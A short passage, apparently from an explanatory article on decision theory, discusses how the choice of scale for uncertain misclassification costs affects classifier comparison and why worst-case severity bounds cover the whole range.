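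The result can also depend on the scale over which costs are treated as equally likely. Suppose a miss is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If every value of c in the corresponding range is equally likely, only about 10% of the weight goes to ratios above 100. If every value of the ratio's logarithm is equally likely, half of it does. A classifier that rarely misses severe cases will look better on the second scale. Flores and colleagues note that researchers have not yet worked out when to use each scale. Their own method fixes the cost ratio and averages over how common the disease is, because averaging over both gives formulas that are hard to interpret and slow to compute.

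Averaging expected harm over the range of plausible severities helps to choose between classifiers, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because the true severities may be at the high end. For a fixed classifier, expected harm never falls when an error becomes more severe, so a bound that holds when every error has its highest plausible severity holds for the whole range.
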